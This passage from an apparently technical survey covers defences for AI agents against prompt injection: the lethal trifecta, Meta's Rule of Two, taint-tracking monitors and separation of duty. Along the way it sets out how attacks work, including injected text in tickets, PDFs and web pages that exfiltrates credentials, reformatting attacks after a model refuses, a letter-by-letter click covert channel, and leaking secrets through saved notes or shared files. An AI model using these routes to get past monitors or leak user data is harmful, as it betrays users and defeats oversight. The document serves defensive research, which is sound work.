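| Supabase's MCP server, July 2025 | Support ticket | Access tokens from a database | New message in the ticket |
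| Notion 3.0, September 2025 | Hidden text in a PDF | Client list | Web search query |
| Salesforce Agentforce, September 2025 | Form for sales enquiries | Customers' email addresses | Address of an image |
| Google Antigravity, November 2025 | Web page with tiny text | Cloud credentials | Address opened in a browser |

Only the Supabase attack used a tool that writes messages. In the others, the data left through features that few people would classify as sending tools. Some vendors had tried to close these routes but missed one. Salesforce, for example, allowed images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, and the researchers bought it.

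The GitHub and Supabase servers each provide all three capabilities in one package. Connecting only one server is therefore no protection.

These cases show that the combination is dangerous in products people use. Willison collected them because they fit the pattern, so they can't show what share of all attacks needs all three capabilities. Most were demonstrations, and in September 2025 Willison told *The Economist* that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way.

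### Meta's Rule of Two and its model

Meta labels its three properties with letters:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a hotel booking. Properties B and C are broader than Willison's versions, so Meta's rule also covers an agent that deletes a company's records without sending them to anyone. A session may have at most two of the properties unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place.

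The name comes from Chromium, the project behind Google's Chrome browser. Its *The Rule Of 2*, which dates from 2019, tells programmers to combine no more than two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. In an unsafe language such as C++, a mistake can let an attacker corrupt the program's memory. Chrome's security team generally refuses to approve new code that has all three. Two months before Meta's post, Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, credited Alex Russell with pointing out the rule's similarity to the trifecta.

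Chromium's programmers can rewrite a component in a safe language and keep everything it does, as they did when they replaced a C++ parser with one written in Rust. Agent developers have no equivalent yet, because it would require a model that reliably ignores injected instructions. Meta presents its rule as necessary until researchers achieve that. In the meantime, a developer who removes A, B or C gives up something the agent was supposed to do.

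In the earlier notation, let A, B and C be the sets of tools with each property. A session with tools H breaks the rule if and only if

H ∩ A ≠ ∅, H ∩ B ≠ ∅ and H ∩ C ≠ ∅.

The family F then contains every set with exactly one tool from each class. Suppose a platform has ten tools, with four only in A, three only in B and three only in C. The rule on classes is short to write down, but it forbids (2⁴ − 1)(2³ − 1)(2³ − 1) = 735 of the 1,024 possible holdings, whereas forbidding a single triple excludes only 128.

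### The email agent under each permitted pair

Meta works through all three pairs for Email-Bot.

| Pair | What the agent keeps | What Meta restricts |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | The private inbox and the ability to send | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends |
| A and C | Strangers' mail and the ability to send | It has no sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment |
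| A and B | Strangers' mail and the private inbox | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft |

Under B and C, the restriction has to cover stored mail as well as new mail. An attacker who takes over a friend's account can still reach the agent.

Under A and B, the agent can still send messages, so the safety of this pair depends on what can happen when a message arrives. Willison describes a case from May 2026 in which Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. Although the user was a trusted recipient, the messages could contain images from other websites, and when the user opened one, loading the image could send an attacker a link to the user's private files. A rule that limits recipients therefore also needs to limit what the messages contain.

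The pair A and C is the least useful for email. In the earlier table of the email agent's rights, an agent with {*m*, *s*} could answer strangers as long as it couldn't see past mail. Meta's version seems to allow this only where the replies can't cause serious harm.

### Harm without private data

Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, praised Meta's rule for covering more than data theft, but objected that untrusted input and the ability to change state can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without B may freely change things, but only those that don't affect its user's security. Meta also changed the label on every pair in its diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

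Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule stricter. If every system in which a change could do serious harm counts as sensitive, an agent that can make such a change has both B and C, so adding A is forbidden. The rule then in effect bans combining untrusted input with harmful actions, which is close to Biba's rule against letting unreliable data influence reliable data. A developer who reads B as "private data" will miss this and may let an agent answer strangers in the user's name.

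A security researcher also asks, in notes on Meta's post, whether changing state includes changing the agent's own memory. If it doesn't, a session with A and B could save an injected instruction that a later session with B and C reads, and each session would appear to have only two of the three properties.

### Flaws that need several tools

Testing by Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026), in *ChainFuzzer*, supports Willison's objection. They looked for flaws in 20 popular open-source agent applications with 998 tools. Their program uses fuzzing, which means trying many varied inputs to find ones that cause a failure:

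1. It searches each tool's code for dangerous operations that the tool's input can influence, such as running a command. It found 199 tools with such operations.
2. It works backwards to find other tools whose output could reach the dangerous one. This produced 2,388 possible chains.
3. A language model writes a request that should lead the agent through the chain, and revises it until the agent completes the chain five times in a row. This worked for 2,213 chains.
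4. The program inserts an attack and checks whether it reaches the dangerous operation. If the model refuses, the program splits, encodes or reformats the attack and tries again.

Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 vulnerabilities in 19 of the 20 applications, and 302 of them (83 percent) needed several tools. In their example, a user asks for a patch to fix a bug, and the agent searches the web, downloads a file, saves it and runs it. Each step is reasonable, but together they let a stranger's website run code on the user's machine.

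Of the 365 flaws, 200 let an attacker influence commands or code that the agent runs. Such an attack can delete files without reading any secret, so a rule that covers only data theft wouldn't prevent it. Outside content triggered 140 of the flaws. In the other 225, the attacker was the agent's own user, whom Willison's rule isn't meant to stop.

The figure of 83 percent is partly a result of the program being designed to find chains, so it doesn't mean that 83 percent of real attacks use several tools. But when Wu and colleagues turned off the search for chains, their program found only 63 vulnerabilities, which shows how much testing one tool at a time can miss.

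Forbidding a chain isn't always the best repair, either. The 365 flaws end in at most 199 dangerous tools, so a better check inside one tool could sometimes fix several flaws at once.

### How the agent rules differ from Kirin's

Kirin also compared a list of capabilities with a list of forbidden combinations. The table sets it beside the two rules for agents.

| | Kirin | Lethal trifecta and Rule of Two |
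|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rule | Security experts, who name exact permissions | Willison and Meta name broad classes, and a developer, administrator or user sorts the tools into them |
| What the check covers | One app's manifest | Everything a session can read and do |
| When it happens | At installation | When someone designs the agent, or when a session starts or runs |
| What follows a match | The phone refuses the app or warns the user | Someone removes a property, starts a new session or supervises the agent |
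| Whom the rule suspects | The app's author | The author of something that an honest agent reads |

The last row shows why the agent rules include untrusted content in the forbidden combination. A malicious app already contains its author's instructions, so it needs only the data and a way to send it out. An agent that isn't malicious must first receive the attacker's instructions. The agent rules can therefore permit {*p*, *s*}, the pair that lets an agent use past mail to write to colleagues. But somebody must then keep untrusted content out of that session, and no operating system offers a permission for reading text from strangers.

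Kirin could also rely on its labels because Android enforces them. An app without the internet permission can't open a connection, whatever its developer claims. MCP tools can carry labels such as "read-only" or "open world" (meaning that the tool deals with outside parties), but the tool's supplier writes them. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) warn that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway. They call the labels hints and recommend sandboxes or network controls for anything that needs a guarantee.

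Matches are also much more common among agents than among apps. Kirin flagged 3.2 percent of popular apps, so refusing the flagged apps affected few users. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, observes that companies' agents often have all three capabilities. A rule that refused such agents outright would block many that companies already use.

### Removing the permission that completes the set

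A system can withhold one permission instead of refusing the whole agent. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) proposes a design that does this for each task, using a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions.

1. A fixed table gives the most permissions an agent in each department may have. Call this set R.
2. A separate language model reads the user's request and predicts which permissions the task needs. Call this set T. The agent can't take part in this decision.
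3. The system computes R ∩ T and checks the result for forbidden combinations. If it contains permission to read the database together with permission to send external email or make web requests, the system removes the permission to communicate.

An attacker who fools the model in step 2 can get only what the department's table allows, and never a combination that step 3 forbids. The agent still gets the remaining tools, so it can do part of the task.

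Noyan aims to prevent the lethal trifecta, but these rules forbid pairs and apply even if the agent never reads untrusted content. They are stricter than Willison's rule and also protect against a model that steals data on its own initiative, which Noyan includes among the threats. Like Kirin, the design treats the software itself as a possible attacker.

The pairs can block ordinary work. Noyan found that analysts often fetch live data from the web for their reports, and added web requests to their department's table. If a report also needs the database, step 3 removes that permission. The analyst could use two sessions, one to download the data and another to combine it with the database. But some combinations are harmless in one session, such as reading a database and notifying another internal system through a web request. Noyan acknowledges that a rule must distinguish internal from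 external addresses to allow this.

Step 2 works poorly for open-ended tasks because it uses only the initial request. An agent investigating a fault may discover from a ticket that it needs to read the source code and then run it. The system must either withhold those permissions and interrupt the work, or grant them in advance and lose much of the benefit.

Noyan hasn't yet tested the complete design against attacks. The July 2026 paper supplies 600 sample requests, each labelled by a language model with the permissions the request needs. A human reviewer independently labelled 60 of them and agreed closely with the model (Cohen's kappa of 0.917, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). This supports the labels, but doesn't show how many attacks the design would stop or how much legitimate work it would block.

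### Tools that belong to every class

One of Noyan's 15 permissions lets the agent run code. Unless the code runs without network access, this permission is also a sending tool, and the agent can still send data after the separate web-request tool is removed.

A shell is the most general tool because it runs whatever command the agent types. An agent can use it to download a stranger's file, read the user's private files and send them out, so it belongs to A, B and C at once. A browser logged in to the user's accounts also belongs to all three. Under the formula above, an agent with such a tool breaks the rule even if it has no other tools. The MCP maintainers write that a single injected instruction can cause a leak from any agent with unrestricted shell access.

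The Antigravity attack shows how a shell undermines limits on other tools. Google's file-reading tools could not open the file containing the user's credentials because the project had marked it as one to ignore. That limit did not cover the shell, so the model printed the file with a shell command instead.

A designer can respond by classifying a tool together with its settings. A shell lacks B and most of C if it runs in a sandbox with no network connection and no private files. Meta suggests running a research agent's browser without the user's logins, so the agent can still browse but can't access the user's accounts. Supabase recommends connecting its server in read-only mode, so that an attacker can't make the agent write stolen data into a support ticket. These settings work only if software outside the model enforces them, and changing them also changes the tool's class.

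### Agents that need all three

Sandboxes help less when the task itself requires private data, outside content and communication. Meta admits that some popular uses don't fit its rule, such as an agent meant to work in the background without stopping for human approval.

One response is to narrow a capability instead of removing it. Willison considers external communication the easiest to restrict without making the agent much less useful. For example, Anthropic let Claude's web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that had appeared in earlier search results or web pages. This kept an injected instruction from making Claude leak a secret by putting it into a new address and opening it.

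In July 2026 Willison reported that Ayush Paul had found a way around this. Paul built a website with a link for each letter and told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter. Every link came from a page Claude had already opened, so the tool allowed it, but the order of the clicks spelled out the user's name, home city and employer, making it a modern form of covert channel. With 26 links to choose from, each click can reveal log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links on the pages it fetched.

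Another reply is that better models may make the rule unnecessary. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code, its programming agent, in auto mode, where software decides whether to allow each action. None of the 720 injection attempts succeeded against three of its models in July 2026. An Anthropic employee suggested the company should have called its report "defeating the lethal trifecta".

This is much better than the filters Willison criticised, but the 720 attempts used only 72 scenarios. The tests of PIGuard showed that a defence can stop every fixed attack and still fail against one adapted to it. Willison also doubts that auto mode could recognise a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to run another package before testing the code. Installing packages is a normal part of programming, and the second package can send out every file it can read. Willison still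 prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause serious harm.

### What current products enforce

Bernstein, a program that manages several coding agents, applies a rule much like Kirin's. According to its *Lethal-trifecta security model*, Bernstein refuses to start an agent whose tools cover all three classes, and it records the refusal. It does this even if the user has chosen a mode that bypasses other permission checks. As with Kirin, the result depends on how someone has classified each tool.

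OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* blocks most external communication, whether or not a session has the other two capabilities. It limits web browsing to stored copies of pages and turns off agent mode and deep research. OpenAI describes these restrictions as deterministic, so they don't depend on a model detecting an attack. Injected text can still reach the model and make its answers wrong.

The mode is optional, and personal users can switch it off for a single chat. It doesn't affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. In company workspaces, administrators choose which connected apps remain available, and OpenAI advises them against actions whose results an attacker might see. It also warns that data could still leak through "unforeseen combinations of capabilities".

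Other products leave more of the decision to the customer. Archestra's *The Lethal Trifecta* recommends building agents with any two of the three capabilities and offers guardrails for individual tools. MCP doesn't enforce a rule on combinations. In March 2026 its maintainers were considering five proposals for new labels or related features, including one by GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. Such labels could help an application detect when tools from different suppliers together provide all three capabilities, if the suppliers are trusted.

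Databricks, a data-management company, describes a policy that lets an agent have all three kinds of tools but blocks it from using them in combination. A person defines which tools belong to each kind. In the company's demonstration, an agent reads a customer's request for a password-reset link and replies by email. The policy allows the reply because the agent hasn't opened any private data, although it has a tool for doing so.

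## Policies that track what an agent session has read, 2025 and 2026

The Databricks policy depends on which data a session has opened as well as which tools it has. Several agent systems from 2025 and 2026 also track what a session has read, as the Chinese Wall and the high-water mark did earlier. They record what enters the context window and check each later tool call against that record.

### Meta's one-way switch

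Meta lets a session change which two of the three risky properties it has. In its example, an agent starts with untrusted input and external communication, so it can browse the web freely. When the agent opens an internal system, which adds the third property, the harness turns off external communication and the session continues.

The switch goes only one way because the context window keeps what it has received. After the switch, the window may contain both a stranger's web page and internal data, so turning communication back on would complete the path from A through B to C. The agent can communicate again only in a new session.

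To do this, a monitor needs two yes-or-no values, one for whether the session has read untrusted content and one for whether it has read private data. The table compares the trifecta rule with the older automaton that forbids sending after any file read. The comparison assumes that every file is private.

| What the session has read | Trifecta rule | No sending after a file read |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | may send | may send |
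| Untrusted content only | may send | may send |
| Private data only | may send | may not send |
| Both | may not send | may not send |

If the user pastes a bank statement into the first message, the harness must set the value for private data to "yes" from the start and turn off sending as soon as the agent opens a stranger's page.

Meta's example mentions only communication, but property C also covers changing state. An instruction the agent read while browsing could still make it delete or alter internal records after the switch. To prevent this, a designer also has to withdraw the tools that can change those records. Meta doesn't detail how to switch safely, but tells readers to look for ways to break the path from A to C.

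### Two-part labels in FIDES

These two values are the smallest version of a label that combines secrecy, as in Bell-LaPadula, with integrity, as in Biba. Microsoft's FIDES (2025) tracks such labels for agents. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) describes FIDES as a planner that tracks confidentiality and integrity labels and enforces its policies deterministically.

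Suppose a designer allows email to outsiders only while a session's label is public, and bank payments only while it is trusted. A session starts at (public, trusted), so the agent may do both. If the agent reads the user's calendar, the label becomes (private, trusted), and the agent may pay bills but not email outsiders. If it opens a stranger's message instead, the label becomes (public, untrusted), and the agent may email outsiders but not pay bills. After reading both, it may do neither. Two-part labels let a designer restrict leaks and harmful changes separately, whereas Meta's property C groups them together.

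In *Tether*, Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026) group FIDES with CaMeL and other designs that separate the choice of tools from the processing of untrusted data. They object that these designs assume that each tool's behavior is known in advance. This assumption is reasonable for a function that sends an email, but not for a shell, where a single command may read ten files and contact a server.

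### The Dynamic Security Control Compositor

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026) presents the Dynamic Security Control Compositor, a Microsoft system from July 2026. It combines secrecy rules with network zones, time limits and standard security controls. The system checks a set of tools before the session starts, then tracks the data that the agent touches.

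Each tool comes with a policy, and the first phase merges these into one policy for the session. The table shows how the rules apply to three tools from the researchers' catalogue: a file reader, a database tool and a code interpreter.

| Part of the policy | How the Compositor combines it | Result for the three tools |
|---|---|---|
| Setting of each security control: allow, restrict or deny | maximum | "deny" for information flow, "restrict" for three others |
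| Secrecy level: Public, Internal, Confidential or Restricted | maximum | Confidential |
| Ban on sending data outside | applies if any tool has it | no ban |
| Network zones where the tool may run | intersection | no limit listed |
| Longest permitted session | minimum of 48, 24 and 12 hours | 12 hours |

A sixth part records whether the tool can send data outside the organisation. The Compositor rejects a set of tools in any of these cases:

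- A tool can send data out, and either another tool bans this or the session's level is Confidential or higher.
- The tools have no network zone in common.
- A tool can send data out, the level is above Public, and a control on boundaries or information flow has the setting "deny".
- A tool's own level is below the session's level. This check applies only in clearance mode, the default.

The alternative, taint mode, omits the last check. A tool with a Public label may then process Confidential data, but its output counts as Confidential.

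Adding a tool can never relax the session's policy, because a longer list can't lower a maximum, raise a minimum or enlarge an intersection. The researchers call this property monotonicity. If the three tools above run in taint mode and someone adds the catalogue's air-gapped laboratory, the level rises to Restricted, a ban on sending data out takes effect, and the time limit falls to two hours.

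The network zones show why the Compositor checks the whole set of tools. Suppose three tools may run in these zones:

Z₁ = {A, B}, Z₂ = {B, C}, Z₃ = {A, C}.

The first two tools share zone B, the last two share C, and the first and third share A. But no zone belongs to all three sets, so the tools can't run together. In the earlier notation, this is a forbidden triple that contains no forbidden pair, so a program that tested only pairs would miss it.

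Schneider and colleagues call the zones the only part of the calculation that can hide a conflict in this way, but in taint mode their rules allow another. For example, a session might combine a web client with no boundary control of its own, a public tool whose boundary control is set to "deny", and a tool that reads Internal data. Any two of these pass, but all three together fail because the session can send data out, has a level above Public and includes a "deny".

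### Why the rejection rates depend on the catalogue

The researchers applied the first phase to every combination of 16 policies, which cover 32 tools. Ten of the tools represent common office systems, and the other 22 imitate a programming agent's tools.

| Combinations tested | Rejected in clearance mode | Rejected in taint mode |
|---|---|---|
| 120 pairs of policies | 79.2% | 42.5% |
| 560 triples of policies | 95.5% | 60.5% |
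| 992 ordered pairs of tools | 71.0% | 32.5% |
| 4,960 triples of tools | 90.7% | 47.4% |

These rates follow from the number of policies at each level. The email policy fails with every other policy. Of the remaining 15, six are at Confidential, four at Internal, three at Public and two at Restricted. In clearance mode, two of these policies pass together only if they have the same level, which allows 15 + 6 + 3 + 1 = 25 of the 120 pairs. In taint mode, the 12 policies above Public can all work together because none of them sends data out. They form 66 pairs, and the three Public policies form another three.

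The rates depend on the catalogue. If an administrator relabelled the four Internal policies as Confidential, clearance mode would allow 49 pairs and reject 59.2 percent, even though the tools were the same. The rates also count every combination equally, while real agents need some combinations far more than others. For example, clearance mode rejects any programming agent that has both the shell and the file reader, because this catalogue labels the shell Restricted and the file reader Confidential.

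Every triple that the Compositor rejected contains a pair that it also rejected. The test therefore includes no case like the three network zones.

### Checking the data as well as the tools

A file reader with a Confidential label may open only public files in a given session. The Compositor's second phase therefore records the data itself. It keeps the highest secrecy level so far, C, and a value φ that is 1 if any data had a ban on leaving the organisation. When the agent opens a resource *r*, the system sets

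C := max(C, C(r)) and φ := max(φ, φ(r)).

In one of the researchers' examples, an agent reads public documents, looks up product prices and then queries employees' salaries. The query succeeds, but it raises the session's level to Confidential and sets the ban. When the agent then tries to upload a file to the cloud, the system blocks the upload and ends the session.

However, the first phase would prevent this session from starting. The Compositor rejects the pair of tools in both modes because the catalogue lists the database policy as Confidential and the upload tool as sending data out. The second phase alone would allow uploads until the agent read the salaries, so running the two phases together removes most of the flexibility of tracking data. Schneider and colleagues tested the second phase on only three scenarios and did not report how often it would interrupt ordinary work.

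They defend strictness on the grounds that a company can notice when the system has rejected harmless work and correct the policy, but can't take back a leak. This argument is weaker if employees respond to refusals by moving the work to an unmonitored agent, just as Nash and Poland's clerks might borrow passwords.

### The cost of a yes-or-no taint

In *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (November 2026), Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues measured how much harmless work a coarse label blocks. They built ActiveSecHarness, a reference monitor for programming agents, and tested it on 12 harmless workflows and 12 attacks of five steps each.

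| Policy | Attacks stopped, out of 12 | Harmless workflows rejected, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Checks each step separately | 8 | 0 |
| Yes-or-no taint lock | 12 | 10 |
| Two-part label | 12 | 0 |

The first policy missed attacks in which every step was within the task's permissions. The taint lock set a single flag once an agent had read anything from outside or any sensitive file. From then on, the agent could not write files, unpack archives, run commands or use the network. The lock stopped 83.3 percent of the harmless workflows, because they began with something like a bug report and then needed to edit code or run tests. Only the two workflows that used no outside material could finish.

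The two-part label records secrecy as Public or Sensitive, and trust as Trusted, Sanitized, Derived or Untrusted. With public data, an Untrusted session can only inspect local files. A Derived session can also edit the project and run tests without a network connection. Sensitive data rules out unrestricted commands and network access, whatever the trust level.

A session that reads a bug report becomes Untrusted, so the finer label alone would not let the work continue. The workflows passed because a function summarised the report and the system then relabelled the summary as Derived. But a summary can repeat an attacker's instruction. The test used scripted tool calls, so no model read a hostile report and then chose what to do. The remaining limits would keep a deceived agent from sending data out, but the agent could still put a flaw into the code it is allowed to edit.

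The lock also blocked more actions than a yes-or-no label has to. A single flag that blocked only unrestricted commands and the network would have allowed most of the same edits and tests, so part of the difference between ten rejections and none comes from the list of blocked actions. With only 12 harmless workflows, the 95 percent confidence interval for the two-part label's false-alarm rate extends from zero to 26 percent.

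### A graph of influences

A monitor can keep a session's history itself instead of summarising it in a label. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) presents SEAgent, a mandatory access control framework that does this. SEAgent builds a graph of users, agents, tools and databases, and adds an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Before each tool call, it compares the paths in the graph with a list of forbidden patterns.

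One rule denies a call if the graph contains a path from an external tool with unfiltered output to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. Another forbids the agent from sending email after it has read highly sensitive personal data. Each rule forbids a pair of rights, and the graph records which rights the agent has already used.

In a system with one agent, every tool result returns to that agent, so the graph contains a path from each earlier read to every later call. The graph then works like a taint on the whole session. With several agents it is more precise, because the taint reaches only those that received the data. In one example, a search agent from an unverified supplier asks a trusted agent to unlock the user's front door. The trusted agent has the right to do this, but SEAgent blocks the request because it traces back to the unverified agent.

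On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded against the unprotected agent 39.14 percent of the time and never against SEAgent. On a different benchmark, API-Bank, SEAgent's false alarm rate was zero in tasks with one or two tools and 5.13 percent in tasks with three or more. The results therefore don't show how many of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks the same rules would block.

Both false alarms on API-Bank involved Wikipedia, and Ji and colleagues suggest labelling it as trusted in practice. But strangers can edit Wikipedia, so that label would remove the alarms by treating untrusted content as safe.

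### Labels that follow files

The systems described so far work best with tools whose effects are clear. Sistla and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed Tether in November 2026 for agents that can run any shell command. It handles each command in four steps:

1. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds back any network requests.
2. It records the command's calls to the operating system, which show the files and connections that the command used.
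3. It translates these into simpler actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy.
4. If the policy permits all of them, it keeps the changes to the files and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Tether keeps one label for the context window and others for the files. In the paper's example, the user doesn't want a company's inventory to reach an outside website, but lets the agent upload a status report to the same site.

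| Command | Report's label afterwards | Context's label afterwards | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Public | allow |
| Copy the inventory into the report | Sensitive | Public | allow |
| Upload the report again | Sensitive | Public | refuse |

The first and third commands are identical, so a monitor that ignores history can't distinguish them. The copy leaves the context's label unchanged because the inventory never enters the context, so the agent can still upload other public files. If the agent displayed the inventory, the context would become Sensitive, and so would anything the agent wrote afterwards.

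Calls to the operating system don't show exactly which data influenced which output. If a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as influenced by the first. This avoids missed flows but causes some false alarms.

The researchers replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks for programming and system administration. Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could model, and stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7 percent). On the same runs, the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5, caught 91.6 percent of attacks and stopped 9.7 percent of harmless runs. When the researchers gave the classifier Tether's policy as text, it caught 89.2 percent of attacks and stopped 3.5 percent of harmless runs.

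Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 came from unrequested edits to protected files and seven from contacting undeclared websites. The other 17 came from reading secret files, often by accident. Searching a whole disk opens every file, so it can taint the session even if the results contain nothing secret.

The test excluded attacks that depend only on meaning, such as a malicious change to a file that the agent may edit. It also excluded background processes and databases, which Tether can block but can't yet follow in detail. The researchers had refined the policy on runs from the benchmarks, so it may do worse on unfamiliar tasks. Even with a false alarm rate of 4.7 percent, if one run in a hundred were an attack and Tether caught them all, only about 18 percent of its alarms would be correct.

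They also used a proof checker to verify seven properties of the policy, including that no data labeled "Secret" enters the context. The proofs cover sequences of simplified actions and assume that Tether has translated the commands correctly. Tests of that translation found gaps, such as a failure to track hard links, which give one file two names. An agent told to defeat the first version succeeded in 40 percent of attempts. After two rounds of repairs, no attempts succeeded.

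### Documents without labels

A monitor can't protect a secret document that nobody has marked as secret. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains guidance on pay that only managers and the human resources department may see. Neither the file's name nor the agent's tools indicate this restriction, so the agent shares the file.

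Wu and Gong, of the software company Atlassian, wrote 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones. The cases involved no attacker, the users acted in good faith, and the tools returned no information about policy. Wu and Gong tested five models and reviewed all 600 runs by hand. Each model broke the policy in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases.

Whether an agent should be allowed to send an email can depend on what it read earlier in the session. For example, an agent might read a partner overview that it is allowed to share, then a confidential quarterly report, and then email the partner a summary of both. The model has the text of both documents but no information that the report must stay inside the company.

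The proposed remedy, Sentinel, keeps a graph of the company's documents, people and projects with their restrictions. Before an outgoing action, it copies the graph, adds the data flows the action would cause, and checks whether the result breaks a rule. These flows include one from every document the session has read, so the summary inherits the report's restriction. Sentinel classified 93.0 percent of the runs correctly, compared with 68.8 percent for a filter that looked only at content.

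This result assumes that the company's records contain the right restrictions. Many companies store restrictions in several systems, and some may be known to employees but not written down. By default, the Compositor treats a session's input as Public if its classification is unknown, which can let unmarked secrets leak. Treating unmarked documents as secret would be safer, but would stop much ordinary work.

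### When taint tracking misses some data

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated what happens when a system fails to notice some untrusted content. In their simulation, taint means that a human must check actions the monitor would otherwise allow. They assumed that the AI model was compromised and would try every available attack, and they scored the harm from 0 to 10.

With a strong monitor that ties each action to the user's task, average harm rose from about 0.2 when the system tracked all taint to 0.69 when it tracked none. Harm was also 0.69 with the monitor alone, so failing to track taint removed the benefit of tracking but added no further harm.

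The result was different with a weaker monitor that checks only the arguments of a call, and it depended on which actions also required approval. When the system asked for approval of every action with a severity of 8 or more, severe actions occurred in 1.7 percent of attacks regardless of taint coverage. A designer might raise that threshold to 10 to save reviewers' time and rely on taint to catch the rest. At that threshold, severe actions occurred in 1.5 percent of attacks with full coverage and 7.7 percent with none.

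These figures depend on assumptions about the model and the reviewers, and the researchers did not test taint tracking with a real model. But the comparison supports their advice not to weaken one safeguard because another usually works.

### When every output carries every label

A language model's output may depend on anything in its context window, so the cautious choice is to give every output the combined label of everything the session has read. With the two-part labels from the FIDES example, a session reaches the most restrictive label after reading one calendar entry and one stranger's message, and it keeps that label until it ends. This label creep happens faster in an agent session than in an office where each process reads only a few files.

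One remedy is to keep data out of the agent's context, as Tether does with its file copies and CaMeL does when its planner handles a value without seeing it. This doesn't help when the agent must read the data to choose its next step.

Another remedy, recommended by Schneider and colleagues, is to split long jobs into shorter chains of tools, each with its own check. Results from a public session may go into a confidential one, but not the other way round. The results also have to keep their integrity label, since they may come from a web page that contained an attack.

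A system can also lower a label deliberately, which is called declassification. The Compositor doesn't allow this. Its designers removed Bell's exemption for trusted subjects, so a session that has read a confidential report can never release even a harmless sentence about it. Sistla and colleagues left declassification out of Tether because their test policy didn't need it, though they say it would be easy to add.

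Hegelich and colleagues distinguish two ways of lowering a label. Sanitising removes things like hidden characters and disguised commands, and changes only the label's trust part, so a sanitised password file is still secret. To lower the secrecy part, the system must remove the secrets or get explicit permission from an operator. This prevents a program that sanitises text from releasing confidential data by mistake.

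Software can remove secrets with a recognisable form, such as access keys. But a person or another model has to judge whether a paragraph reveals a planned merger, or whether a summary still contains an attacker's request.

### Resets, memory and shared files

A policy may clear the label when a new session starts, since the context is then empty, but this is safe only if no data survives from the old session. An agent escapes the rule if it saves a note in one session and reads it in another that has no record of where the note came from, much as Brewer and Nash's analyst did by switching programs.

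Ji and colleagues considered what SEAgent should keep between a user's requests. If it keeps both the context and the graph of influences, a web search in one request can cause a false alarm in a later, unrelated one. If it clears only the graph, it can miss an attack. For example, a search result might contain an instruction to grant access to the user's location at the next request. That instruction would stay in the context after SEAgent had deleted the record of where it came from.

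SEAgent therefore clears both and keeps a separate memory:

1. It stores each user request and tool result with its source.
2. When a new request arrives, a language model selects the earlier entries that the agent needs.
3. The system puts those entries into the new context and restores their connections in the graph.

The selecting model may only pick stored entries, not rewrite them. If it wrote a summary instead, an instruction from a web page could return without its source. Even with selection, a hostile entry might influence which other entries the model picks. This would be an implicit flow in Denning's sense, although each selected entry would still carry its own source.

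Memory that records sources also makes some tasks harder. In the API-Bank test that used it, SEAgent made 68.29 percent of tool calls correctly on average, compared with 72.97 percent for an agent that kept everything. In tasks with two tools, the figures were 50.00 and 74.39 percent. In a test with longer conversations among several agents, SEAgent met more of its overall goals and used fewer tokens than the comparison system, but the researchers turned off labelling and policy enforcement for that test.

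When a harness resumes a session, it needs to restore the session's secrecy level along with the transcript. If it restores only the transcript, the session starts at Public with confidential text already in its context. The Compositor can start a session at a given level, so a harness could store the level with the transcript.

Files create the same problem between agents. In one attack that Hegelich and colleagues tested, the first agent reads a secret, encodes it and writes it to notes.txt. A second agent reads the file and sends its contents to an approved website. The agents' permissions allow each step, and the policy that checked steps separately did not block the attack.

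ActiveSecHarness stops it with a ledger that stores a label for every file in the shared workspace. Let L(A) be an agent's label and L(f) a file's. When agent A writes to file *f*, and when agent B later reads it, the system sets

L(f) := L(f) ⊕ L(A) and L(B) := L(B) ⊕ L(f).

When the second agent opens notes.txt, it becomes Sensitive and loses network access. Encoding the secret makes no difference, because the ledger tracks the file rather than its contents. The check took about 24 millionths of a second per step, even in runs of 50 steps.

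The ledger covers only the workspace that the monitor controls. If one agent puts text into an online document and another agent downloads it, the second agent's monitor must be able to identify the document and look up its label. A user who copies an answer from one chat window into another removes the label, and the new session treats the text as the user's own words.

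## Separation of duty among agents, reviewers and people, 2026

A ledger of file labels tracks what passes between agents, but an agent with the necessary rights can still both propose and carry out a dangerous action. Separation of duty would require a second party to approve the action first. For an AI agent, that party may be a copy of the same model, another model, a fixed program or a person who has already approved dozens of requests that day. The classical rules relied on people having separate interests and risking punishment if they helped with a fraud. Several experiments from 2026 measure what a second party adds when it is software or a tired person.

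### Four roles for each action

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, puts four roles between an agent's idea and its effect on the computer:

1. A planner drafts an action.
2. A policy gate compares the action with 17 fixed rules, then allows it, refuses it or asks a person.
3. An executor checks the approval again and carries out the action.
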